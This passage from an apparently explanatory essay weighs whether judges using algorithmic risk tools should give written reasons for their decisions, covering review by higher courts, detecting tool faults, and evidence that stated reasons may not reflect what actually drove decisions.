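An organisation could save time by recording people's first answers and asking for reasons only when the algorithm's answer differs. People would have to give reasons even if they then switched to the algorithm's answer, so they couldn't avoid the work by giving in, as they can when only a final disagreement needs a reason. In the invented example, this would require reasons in 30 cases instead of 100. No experiment has tested whether it would keep the benefits of always requiring reasons.

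### Why require reasons if accuracy doesn't improve?

Written reasons can be useful after the decision. They let a higher court check the judge's reasoning, as in New Jersey, and let a defendant challenge a factual mistake. In Utah, judges made their first decisions from files alone, with no hearing, and a later court could change them. With written reasons, that court would know what to re-examine. If having to write reasons made first decisions slightly worse, better review could make up for it. In the harmful version of the invented example, review would have to correct at least 2.4 additional mistakes per 100 decisions to do so.

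Written reasons may also reveal faults in the tool. If many judges write that it gives too much weight to pending charges, its developers know what to investigate. Writing reasons might help people keep their skills by giving them practice at reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that long-term dependence on AI could weaken those skills, but whether writing reasons would prevent this is untested.

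A serious objection is that written reasons may not describe what drove the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review several studies of judges that support this objection. In one from 1975, judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, including criminal history, employment and local ties, but they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In trademark cases, US federal courts say they weigh up to thirteen factors, but only two seem to decide the result. Such studies can't prove that the other factors never matter, because several factors often favor the same outcome. Still, if judges can follow a prosecutor's recommendation while citing other reasons, they can also follow an algorithm's that way.

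This objection matters less for review than for other uses of written reasons. An appeal court can assess whether the stated reasons support the decision, even if something else prompted it. In the Mercedes case, the Supreme Court of New Jersey could criticise the judge's reasons without knowing what had led him to his decision.

But an organisation can't use written reasons to find out how much an algorithm influences its staff. It would instead have to withhold the advice in some randomly chosen cases, as the researchers did in Wisconsin.
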